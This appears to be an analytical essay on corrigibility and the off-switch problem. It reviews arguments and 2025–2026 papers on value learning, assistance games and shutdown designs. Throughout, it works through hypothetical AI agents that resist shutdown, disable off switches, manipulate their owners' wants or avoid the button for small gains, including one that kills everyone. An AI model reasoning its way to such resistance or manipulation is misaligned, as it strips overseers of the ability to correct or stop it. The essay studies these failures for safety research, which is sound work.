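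The agent would keep deferring only if it learned from the shutdown attempt that its reasoning is unreliable, and also believed that no further reasoning or evidence could help it find the mistake. The calculation with w shows that probabilities can express such a belief. Yudkowsky did not know how to make a highly intelligent agent hold it, though he suggested looking for a model in Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which whatever a person decides turns out to be wrong.

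## Whether an agent that has learned everything still needs to be stopped

If Yudkowsky is right, an agent stops deferring once it has learned all it can, or sooner if it sees that point coming. This matters most if the agent has settled on the wrong goal, because its owner then has a strong reason to switch it off and it no longer has a reason to let her. If it has learned exactly what she wants, she has little reason to switch it off.

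### Two ways for learning to end

An agent that updates its probabilities correctly will converge on a person's true values if its prior gives those values some probability, its model of how people act on their values is right, and the evidence can distinguish the true values from the alternatives.

The condition on the prior is easy to meet if the designer has thought of the right hypothesis. Suppose the robot initially gives that hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance, and each observation is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Twenty observations bring the odds to about even, and thirty bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in its favor. But if the prior probability is zero, no amount of evidence will raise it.

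A robot whose prior excludes the truth may still become confident, because it settles on whichever of its hypotheses best fits the evidence. Suppose it believes that its owner wants either tea or coffee, when she wants hot water. It expects a tea drinker to take the tea mug on three mornings out of four and a coffee drinker to take it on one. She takes whichever mug is clean, which is the tea mug on 30 of 50 mornings. Each of those mornings triples the odds in favour of tea, and each of the other 20 divides them by three. The final odds are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, so the robot makes tea. If she objects, it can treat her objection as a mistake, since it already assumes that she makes some.

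The robot could have noticed a problem by checking how well its model fit the data. A real tea drinker would take the tea mug on 30 or fewer of the 50 mornings only about 1.4% of the time. But updating only compares the hypotheses with one another, so it does not reveal that they all fit poorly.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander distinguishes two ways of succeeding with AI. We could build a corrigible AI, or we could build what he calls a sovereign, an AI so good that nobody would want to stop or redirect it. If all three conditions hold, value learning eventually produces a sovereign, and the loss of deference does no harm. But Alexander adds that nobody realistically expects to build a sovereign at the first attempt, and that the point of corrigibility is to make failed attempts survivable.

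### Paperclips in the right colour

Alexander illustrates the bad case with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, and its best guess is blue. When people see what it is doing, they try to shut it down.

Humans can give the AI a reason to accept shutdown. If it goes ahead now, it may make paperclips in the wrong colour. If it lets humans take over, they will make other things, but they will probably use a lot of their favourite colour, and the AI may care more about colour than about paperclips.

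Suppose the right colour accounts for 0.9 of the AI's utility and paperclips for 0.1, and the AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the favourite colour is blue. Blue paperclips are worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. If people left to themselves would achieve 60% of the possible value from colour, shutdown is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the AI should accept it. In Alexander's story, however, the AI asks people their favourite colour, and they say red. Red paperclips are worth 1, so the AI kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

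This AI is uncertain about something people actually value, and it treats what they tell it as evidence. It defers to them until it has the answer to one question. Its mistake is in the part of the goal it never doubted, as with the sign error in Carey's games.

Alexander concedes that the example might feel like cheating because he has assumed an absurdly bad goal. But he argues that everyone expects real value learning to end up with something different from the true utility function, and that the same reasoning applies if the difference is 1% or 0.1%. He is right about the incentive to resist, since even a small difference can lead the agent to prefer its own plan to shutdown, but it doesn't follow that the harm would be similar.

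### Russell's replies and Yudkowsky's answers

Alexander published a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the article. One dispute was over Alexander's claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning had worked in practice, for example in helicopter aerobatics, where an AI inferred a few parameters from a skilled pilot's flying. But modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network to get better results, and Alexander saw no natural place in that process for uncertainty about values.

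Russell objected that this was true only of AI based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. He pointed out that AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, is partly an old-fashioned program that searches a tree of possible moves.

Yudkowsky accepted that such methods can produce systems that seem to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, if conditions don't differ too much from training. But he thought the methods might stop working as the systems become generally intelligent, and that programmers can specify a goal only in terms of the system's inputs or in an environment they fully understand. For instance, they could train a system to make a webcam image look a certain way, but would not know how to give it a goal about the actual paperclips in front of the camera.

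Russell also thought that Alexander undervalued the step from writing down human values to writing down a method for learning them. Alexander had argued that this only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to program the rules for working out what people want. Those rules are hard to choose. An AI that went by the reward signals in Alexander's brain might conclude that he wants heroin, and one that went by his behavior as he rewrote the article might conclude that he likes to write and delete text while frowning.

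In reply, Russell compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess the answer, but a person can write a procedure for finding it and prove that the procedure works. Computer science consists largely of this kind of work.

Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he doubted that anyone could state one, and predicted that any attempt in English would be either too vague to mean anything or fatal in a way he could demonstrate. He also argued that even a perfect rule would produce a sovereign, which would not let people edit it, even to add a line of code the programmers had left out.

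Russell's comparison supports value learning as a way to get the goal right, but value learning gives no protection if the goal is wrong. A procedure for computing square roots is safe to rely on because somebody has proved it correct, and nobody has a comparable proof for a procedure that learns human values.

### A weak prior that gradually converges

Russell's remaining objection was that the AI would in fact let people switch it off. He described an AI that starts with a weak prior P₀(U) over utility functions and gradually converges, with beliefs P_t(U) at time t. It could maximise the average utility under those beliefs if it could learn nothing more, but as long as it can learn more, it will generally act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

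This also applies to the plan of avoiding shutdown to learn first. Continuing to observe could use scarce resources or block a railway line, so an AI that is not sure people would allow it should ask. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI could foresee the end of this cautious period and protect itself in advance. Alexander did not feel able to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky, but thought the answer depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. If so, he thought Yudkowsky's argument made sense, and if not, Russell's.

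Russell thought the paperclip example depended on an absurd prior. For the AI to become certain of such a bad goal, its designers would have had to give zero probability to every possibility except paperclips in one of three colours. He said this repeated the familiar point that an AI with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

That is a fair description of the example, but a wrong model of human behaviour can also make an AI certain of a wrong utility function, even if its prior includes every utility function. The robot whose owner ordered the wrong drink out of habit had the right drink among its hypotheses, but further evidence only made it more confident in the wrong one.

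Russell added that a small gap in the prior would do little damage. He argued that if the prior excludes the true function U* but includes a function U′ that differs from it by 0.1%, an AI that maximises U′ will still give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. This is probably much more than they would achieve on their own.

Whether Russell is right depends on how one measures the difference. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the two functions never differ by more than ε for any outcome. Choosing the best outcome according to U′ instead of U* then loses at most 2ε, because U′ can overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. With ε = 0.001, people keep nearly everything, as Russell says. But one could also call the difference 0.1% if the functions disagreed on only one outcome in 1,000. If U′ gives that outcome the highest score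 and it is actually worthless, the AI will pick it and people will get nothing.

Yudkowsky did not dispute Russell's arithmetic. He worried that for any learning rule people now know how to state, the average utility function left at the end of learning will be far from human values, and maximising it will destroy everything people care about. He did not derive this in the exchange, just as Russell did not derive his claim that a weak prior will end up close enough.

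Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) also addresses the possibility that none of the agent's hypotheses is true. According to *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review by someone who spent two summers at Russell's research centre, Russell recommends making sure that the truth is among the hypotheses and letting the agent add features nobody had thought of. The reviewer calls this a partial answer because it deals with errors in the model, but the agent might still work out everything a person would do and then stop accepting correction. The reviewer allows that this may be fine if knowing everything a person would do reveals what they want.

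The review describes another possible error, in which the agent learns the preferences of the wrong entity. Before training, the designers have to specify a particular person in the agent's world model, which does not exist yet and may divide things up differently than they do. If they specify the person slightly wrong, the agent will learn the preferences of something that is not quite that person. A prior that includes every possible set of human values would not prevent this.

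### When behaviour fits several accounts of a person

Perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour may not reveal what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

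Suppose the robot's owner drinks coffee every morning. At least three accounts of her fit this equally well:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does | What a robot that believes this should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | She picks what is best for her | Drinks coffee | Make coffee |
| To avoid coffee | She always picks what is worst for her | Drinks coffee | Keep coffee away from her |
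| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit | Drinks coffee | Anything |

All three accounts predict with certainty that she will drink coffee, so watching her do it for another thousand mornings will not change their relative odds. Watching her in other situations doesn't help either, because each account can be extended to predict whatever she does there. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

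This is a stronger obstacle than a shortage of data, because the paper assumes the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation. Such an agent is fully updated but may still have no idea what she wants. Whatever it does, under some reward function its choice would fall short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

When theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits a person's behaviour has to generate that behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. In one account that is hardly any longer, she follows that behaviour and wants nothing. In another very short account, she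 is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Both are therefore among the simplest accounts, but neither is useful to a robot trying to help her.

Simplicity also fails to separate a plausible account from its opposite. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

so a person with the opposite desires and the opposite way of pursuing them would behave identically. Reversing both signs takes only a few extra instructions. One could object that even a few extra instructions count, because a standard simplicity prior halves an account's probability for each additional bit, so ten more bits would make it about 1,000 times less likely. But this preference depends on the programming language, which may happen to make the reversed version the shorter one, and no observation could correct it.

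The paper's claim that a sensible account is much more complex than the useless ones has weaker support. A sensible account has to identify which parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. The account would have to include the size of this bias for each good, such as chocolate or wine. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and with the order of the questions. This suggests that behaviour alone doesn't contain the information needed to identify mistakes. Still, a complicated account could be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, and the authors present their claim about complexity as a conjecture. The proof that any reward function can fit the behaviour does not depend on this claim.

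They illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has four tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and either one explains the call.

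In real life, an observer could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but drawing a conclusion from this requires assuming a good deal about how people pursue what they want. Looking at her reasoning directly might also help, if the observer could tell what each part refers to.

### How much a designer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, did not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a minimal set would be enough for an agent to infer the rest from data.

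In the coffee example, two assumptions would be enough. If the robot assumes that its owner chooses what is good for her more often than not, it can rule out the explanation that she always picks the worst option. If it also assumes that people don't go to much trouble for things they don't care about, it can rule out the explanation that she drinks coffee from fixed habit the first time she walks to the shop in the rain to get some. Neither assumption is specific to coffee, and both would help the robot learn many of her other preferences.

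The Occam's razor result does not refute Russell, because an assistance game already includes a model of how the human's actions depend on her reward. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that anyone who sets up such a game has to commit to some model of this kind. It also argues that the required prior, which covers values and behaviour together, is essentially the same as the assumptions that overcome the Occam's razor result.

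But this limits how weak Russell's prior can be. It can leave open what people want only if it makes fairly definite assumptions about how their wants affect what they do. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may become very confident in the wrong values, and data about behaviour cannot be relied on to expose the error. Modest assumptions may be enough to get most of a person's preferences right, but it is harder to say whether they are enough for an agent that will no longer accept correction, because its remaining errors would be permanent.

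A further difficulty is that an agent may manipulate people even when it is nearly sure that this won't give them what they really want. Suppose serving the owner's present tastes is worth 8, but the robot could instead make her crave something very easy to supply. It is 99% sure that the craving would not reflect what she really wants, in which case manipulating her is worth 7.9. If the craving did count, satisfying it would be worth 100. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.99 × 7.9 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 8.82, which is more than 8, so the robot does it. An appendix to the 2017 paper describes this mechanism and compares it to Pascal's wager. The paper also remarks that if people are irrational, a robot that best served their preferences would take control away from them.

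The reply in the LessWrong discussion is that the human's reward function in a CIRL game is fixed, so an agent that plays optimally cannot gain by rigging what it learns. This is true under the rules of the game, but the designer still has to decide how the fixed function applies to such cases. If someone starts to want heroin after an AI has given it to him, the prior determines whether the AI concludes that he wanted it all along.

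### Assistants trained by solving assistance games

Alexander's claim that nobody knew how to fit assistance games into modern AI was reasonable in 2022 but is now out of date. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell, trained a neural network to play a large assistance game.

In their game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without being told what the house should look like. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players receive +1 for each correct change to the blocks and −1 for each incorrect one.

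A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly because it had to learn to guess the goal and to act on its guesses at the same time. Early in training, most of the assistant's actions were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. Its network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to choose an action. With the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero completed 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

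The assistant was also useful to real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

This answers Alexander's objection that gradient descent has no place for uncertainty about goals, since gradient descent trains the network to predict probabilities over goals. It also supports Russell's suggestion that combining deep learning with search would help. Yudkowsky's point about specifying goals still stands, because the programmers know the whole environment and define success by counting blocks. During training, they can compare the network's predictions with the true goal, which nobody could do for human values in general.

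The experiment provides very little evidence about shutdown. The players can only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so there is no off switch for the person to press or the assistant to disable. When the person breaks a block, the assistant learns something about the house, and it has no reason to resist because its goal is to build the same house. The goals in the tests are new, but they come from the same collection of houses as the training goals, so the assistant's expectations are roughly right. This is the favourable case, in which learning leads to the correct goal.

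Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct actions. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. A shared reward removes that motive, but an assistant with the wrong idea of the goal would still have a motive to resist a person who wanted to switch it off because of that error.

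The paper leaves language models to future work. It suggests treating each message as a move, with one language model playing the human and another judging whether the assistant has completed a task that it had to discover from the conversation. A few months later, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) said that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language model agents. It proposed a version for preferences that people express in ordinary language and that change over time. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains assistants to leave people with more choices, which it describes as a special case of an assistance game where the number of useful choices stands in for the person's reward. The assistant then doesn't have to work out what the person wants, but this approach depends on the designers being right that more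 choice is good for that person.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the off-switch game. Its assistant compares the value of acting at once with the value of asking first, minus the burden the question places on the user. It needs no additional training. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often acted without asking.

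Their method also offers a partial version of Russell's remedy for a prior that excludes the truth. A user might want too many different things to list, so a language model generates a small set of possibilities and can add more as the conversation continues. This can fill in a possibility that was missing at the start, but only if the language model generates it later.

Here too, the assistant cannot resist. In one version of the game, the user can end the conversation after the assistant acts, and the assistant has no move that would override that decision. Testing Yudkowsky's objection would require an assistant that can block its off switch and a person whose goal is not among those the assistant considers possible.

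## Shutdown designs that do not rest on value uncertainty alone

The critics of value uncertainty wanted to keep value learning, but also to give the agent a reason to shut down that would still hold after its learning had finished or gone wrong.

### A small part that programmers can verify

Carey ends his paper on incorrigibility by describing what a value learner would need. A small, simple shutdown module, which programmers could ideally verify rigorously, would watch for shutdown commands. The system would then have to meet three requirements:

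1. The module can override the value learner's actions.
2. The value learner has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The value learner has some small incentive to keep the module.

These requirements should hold across a broad range of errors in the reward function, the prior and the list of available actions. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe a design that meets them within the CIRL framework, but he did not present one.

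An override is not enough, because in his own games the robot avoided the button for a gain of 0.01, even with utility indifference. The third requirement is meant to outweigh such small gains.

The necessary size of the incentive is hard to predict. Carey's faulty robot expected to gain 0.07 by avoiding an accidental shutdown, so a reward of 0.1 for staying within reach of the button would have kept it there. But if the programming error had also made every value 1,000 times too large, the robot would have expected to gain 70 by avoiding the button, so no fixed reward is large enough for every possible error. A designer could instead cap what the rest of the reward function can offer, remove the gain from avoiding the button, or rank shutdown above everything else. Three designs published in 2025 use these approaches.

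### An agent that distrusts its own conclusions

Carey's module would leave the value learner's reasoning as it is and add a safeguard. Yudkowsky wanted to change the reasoning so that a shutdown attempt would make the agent distrust even its final conclusions. He suggested the Death in Damascus problem as a model.

In that puzzle, a man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and one of the two cities will be fatal to him. Death, who predicts people's decisions extremely well, has told him that he will choose the fatal one. If the man decides to stay, he has reason to think that Damascus is the fatal city and that he should flee. If he then decides to flee, he has the same kind of reason to stay. Thinking longer doesn't help, because Death's prediction already takes that thinking into account.

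Ordinary self-doubt need not lead a robot to shut down. Suppose a household robot has narrowed its owner's preference to tea or cocoa, concludes that she wants tea, and then learns that its conclusion is probably wrong. It can make cocoa instead. A robot in the position of the man in Damascus would believe that if it settled on cocoa, cocoa would be wrong too. If it expects whatever drink it finally chooses to be wrong 99 times in 100, making a drink is worth 0.01 to it. Shutting down and letting her make her own is worth 0.6, so it shuts down.

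Such a robot would still accept shutdown once it had nothing left to learn, because it would distrust what it had learned. It could also accept shutdown despite a mistake in its list of possible goals. But the distrust is part of the robot's beliefs, and a programming error in those beliefs could remove it.

Yudkowsky did not turn the idea into a formal model. Decision theories differ on what the man should do, and Yudkowsky was not sure that any of them offered reasoning he could adapt. The robot also has weaker grounds for its belief than the man, because Death has predicted the man's final decision, while an owner who reaches for a switch has not predicted everything the robot might later work out. A robot that weighs evidence properly would therefore need some other reason to think that all its future conclusions will be wrong. Finally, it has to trust one conclusion, that it should shut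 down, while distrusting the rest. If the designer programs in that exception, the robot is obeying a fixed rule, much as it would with Carey's override.

### Paying the agent to defer

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, caps the reward for the task and makes deference worth more than the task could ever be. The setting is a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which the assistant can also send the human messages. The assistant has five separate utility functions:

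1. **Deference:** +1 if it proposes an action and waits, −1 if it acts or switches itself off without asking.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty for side effects on a range of other goals, which can include keeping its own values unchanged.
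5. **Task:** its ordinary usefulness, which must lie between −B and B.

The assistant maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights decrease from first to last, with gaps large enough to stop the task from outweighing the safety terms. For deference, the condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Nayebi proves that in a single round, an assistant with exactly these utilities always waits for the human if it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids the side effects. It pursues the task only within those limits. The rules of the game guarantee that an order to switch off works once the assistant has waited, so the theorem assumes Carey's first requirement.

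In the grinder example, B is 20. Weights of 200, 120, 110, 100 and 1 satisfy the conditions if the mildest side effect that counts scores −0.5. Suppose the robot is certain that grinding is worth 10, but its owner wrongly stops it 5% of the time. Counting only the deference and task terms, acting at once scores −200 + 10 = −190, and waiting scores 200 + 9.5 = 209.5. So this robot waits even though it has nothing left to learn, whereas the robot in the original off-switch game would have gone ahead without asking.

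It would also wait for the toddler in the self-driving car to decide, because the deference term rewards asking regardless of how good the answer is likely to be. In the earlier example, letting the toddler decide lost 2.6 per trip. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. The proof that this design does people no harm on average assumes that the human stops every action she expects to be worse than shutdown, and that shutting down at the start would not be harmful on average.

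A sign error in the task reward does not remove the deference. Carey's faulty function gave grinding a value of up to 54, so with B set to 54 or more, the robot would still ask and the owner could still refuse. An error in the deference term is much more serious. Nayebi's second theorem limits the chance of a safety failure when the utilities are learned and therefore slightly wrong:

Chance of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

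C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With the weights above, C is about 0.14, so even with perfect planning, the bound is informative only if the model error is below about 1.8. Reversing the sign of the deference term would produce an error of 400. The abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, which are averages, but the theorem uses the largest error in any situation. A learned model could have a small average error and still be badly wrong in the rare situation where someone needs to stop the agent.

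The extension to many rounds relies on a stricter assumption than it first appears. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights and Bα₅, where γ is the discount factor, the value the agent now places on one unit of reward in the next round. The margin for caution is less than α₄, and the conditions on the weights make that sum more than 4.5α₄, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 0.1. An agent that cares so little about the future has hardly any reason to resist shutdown in order to learn more. The theorem therefore does not cover the far-sighted agents that Yudkowsky worried about.

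Without steep discounting, the deference reward could become a reason to avoid shutdown. With γ = 0.9, an endless series of future rewards for waiting would be worth 1,800 now. The robot would lose at most 620 on deference, switch access and caution in the round when it disabled the switch. If being off earns nothing, the robot could do better by disabling the switch and then collecting deference rewards for asking an owner who can no longer stop it.

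The bound also weakens quickly with more rounds. With γ below 0.1, the formula multiplies the error by more than 11,000 over five rounds. The assistant must also pass on its values to every agent it creates, and Nayebi builds this into the action that creates them.

Nayebi proves that if an attacker rewrites the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). Checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible. The result also does not rule out verifying one small, fixed program, which is what Carey had in mind.

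The July 2025 abstract of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claimed the "first implementable framework for corrigibility". The version published in February 2026 instead claims the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game. The paper contains no experiments, and Nayebi says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Soares and colleagues' doubts about penalties for deception also apply to the truthfulness term. Nayebi expects the caution term to catch true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes, so this protection depends on which side effects the designer measures.

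### Removing the gain from avoiding the button

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to make an agent with any starting goal accept changes to that goal, including shutdown. The agent doesn't have to care what people want. Hudson considers it a weakness of the off-switch game that its agent must already be trying to maximise human utility.

The method first gives the agent a free way to refuse. With every action, it also chooses whether to accept or reject any official order to change its goal or shut down. It then predicts how well the action would serve its original goal if it rejected such orders. The agent receives this predicted value as an immediate reward whether it chooses to accept or reject, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

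Reward = Q(action, rejecting orders) + δ if it accepts

Q is the predicted long-term value under the original goal. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward, but it can still plan for the long term because Q includes the future consequences of its action.

Suppose grinding coffee is worth 10 by the robot's original goal, and unplugging the off switch first uses up 1. The owner will order the robot to stop if she can. With δ = 0.5, the choices are worth:

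| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Grind and reject orders | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch and reject orders | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept orders | 9 | 9.5 |
| Grind and accept orders | 0 | 10.5 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by ignoring a human's order to stop, but with the transformed goal it leaves the switch alone and obeys the order. Unplugging the switch no longer helps the robot, because the prediction is already based on it being able to refuse orders without losing anything.

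Utility indifference also compensates an agent for shutdown, but it gives the agent a reason to make itself believe that it would have done very well by continuing. Hudson's design gives the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so an action that changes the agent's beliefs or goal cannot increase the reward for choosing it.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal does not value preventing updates for its own sake. Hudson also proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first official order arrives. This second result requires the world to respond to the agent's actions in the same way whatever the agent's goal, except that the chance of an update failing may depend on the goal.

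The incentive to accept orders does not depend on uncertainty, so it remains when the robot has nothing left to learn. It also remains when the original goal contains a sign error. Carey's faulty robot, which expected 28 from grinding, would now get 28 for grinding and rejecting orders or 28 + δ for grinding and accepting them. Hudson points out that the incentive is the same however inaccurate the prediction is, as long as the designer uses the same prediction for both choices.

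That protection covers only the choice between accepting and rejecting an order. If the robot in the table overestimates the value of unplugging the switch by more than 1, it will unplug the switch. It would still accept an order after that, but no order could reach it.

Carey's gain of 0.01 causes a similar problem even when the predictions are accurate. If the robot can use the button's parts for something else, dismantling the button serves its goal better, and would do so even if no order could ever change that goal. Hudson's definition counts the robot as corrigible because avoiding updates is not its reason for dismantling the button, but the owner still loses her way to stop it. In a footnote, Hudson warns designers to make it disadvantageous to disrupt the system that carries official orders, which is close to Carey's third requirement.

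The method extends to agents that the first agent creates. An update to any of them needs the approval of all its predecessors, and the first agent receives a large penalty for creating one that does not follow the same rules. Hudson acknowledges that this part is more stylised. The designer would have to recognise every action that creates another agent, and an agent might put a lot of effort into finding one that the designer's definition misses.

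Hudson tested the transformation in two small simulated worlds. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile sent a shutdown signal nine times in ten. Only one tile's signal was legitimate, and the agent could disable either tile by pressing a button. The transformed agent accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs when both tiles were active at the start, and in 92% when the tile with the illegitimate signal was already disabled.

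An agent that was hard-coded to obey the legitimate signal did much worse. With only that tile active, it learned to disable the tile in 80% of runs and shut down in less than 2%. Carey had predicted this behaviour for an override that the agent can avoid.

The other agents, which could reject the signal and had no transformation, shut down in fewer than 10% of runs. One of them should have learned to seek the signal, because its reward for shutting down was 128, four times its reward for reaching its goal. The comparison therefore partly reflects how easily the different designs learn.

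In the second world, an agent collected fruit and was ordered to change its goal when it picked certain unripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted the change in 95–98% of test environments. The agent that could not refuse changed its goal in only 30–65%, because it often avoided that fruit.

Hudson says that experiments with language models are still needed. A corrigible agent can do permanent damage before anyone corrects it. This design may add to that risk, because the agent chooses its actions as if nobody will interrupt it, so it could start something that is safe only if finished. Hudson proposes choosing an original goal that already includes caution and keeping people informed, but an error in the goal could remove those too.

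### Ranking the shutdown order first

Nayebi's deference term has a large but finite weight. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) instead gives the shutdown order strict priority. It combines this with two conditions for an assistant that defers on ordinary decisions.

One condition is that the assistant is uncertain about the human's utility, as in the original off-switch game. An assistant without that uncertainty does not defer to the human if answering its question is any burden to her, even if she never errs.

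The assistant must also allow for incomplete preferences. Suppose the owner values both good coffee and quiet but has no fixed way of weighing them. If a designer forces her to choose, she may pick coffee one day and quiet the next. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the change as a mistake, and if it is certain of that function, it will stop deferring to her. If she can instead answer that neither option is better, the assistant can learn two utility functions, one for each value. Benavoli and colleagues prove that leaving the decision to a rational owner is then never a dominated choice, even for an assistant certain of both functions.

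For shutdown, they describe each possible outcome by whether the robot is off and what happens to its task. They require the robot never to block a shutdown the human has ordered and never to cause one she has not ordered. They also assume that the value of following the order and the value of the task do not affect each other, so the robot can add them. They prove that the robot can meet both requirements for every task only if the value of being off depends on what the human has ordered.

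A bonus for following the shutdown order would make the robot obey if it were larger than any possible gain from the task. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and the bonus is 50. The robot obeys if it has one task to finish, but with six tasks it could gain 60 by evading shutdown. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 10 is no better than infinity plus 5, so the robot could no longer tell a good task from a poor one.

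The solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares how well its options follow the shutdown order and considers the task only to break ties. No number of completed tasks can make up for disobeying one order. The utility is called "non-Archimedean" because it lacks a property of ordinary numbers, that enough small amounts eventually exceed any large one.

The robot does not need any uncertainty to obey, so it still shuts down when it has nothing left to learn. It also obeys no matter how large the error in its task utility is. Carey's faulty robot would stop when told to, whether it valued grinding at 54 or 54 million. The priority rule itself must be correct, and the paper recommends building it in and learning only the task utility. If a robot learned the rule from examples that left out what the human had ordered, it might learn a general preference for being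 off or for staying on, depending on which was more common in the examples.

The proof treats the owner's order as fixed, so it does not cover a robot that can influence whether she gives one. Such a robot would fully satisfy the rule either by shutting down when told to or by staying on when not told to. These outcomes tie on the first comparison, and the task then breaks the tie in favour of staying on. The robot would therefore have a reason to soothe its owner or take a route that avoids the button. The paper leaves decisions over time for later work and mentions that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate its button later.

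Strict priority also causes difficulties when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above every other instruction, which might refuse to drive to fetch coffee because any drive has a small chance of killing someone. They consider a shutdown order easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But almost anything a robot does could slightly change its chance of hearing the next order. If it maximised the probability of obeying before considering anything else, it would give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability by one in a billion.

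The paper says that lexicographic utilities can solve the shutdown problem as it defines it, but it explicitly does not claim to offer a definitive solution to alignment. Its simulations test deference under uncertainty but not the priority rule, and it leaves implementing that rule for future work.

The word "requires" in the title also needs qualifying, because the paper's argument for uncertainty assumes a robot whose only aim is to get the best result for the human. Nayebi's agent defers without uncertainty because it earns a separate reward for deferring, and Hudson's accepts shutdown for the same reason. But a designer who replaces uncertainty with a reward or a fixed priority has to decide in advance whose orders count, whereas the self-driving car could infer that it should ignore the toddler.
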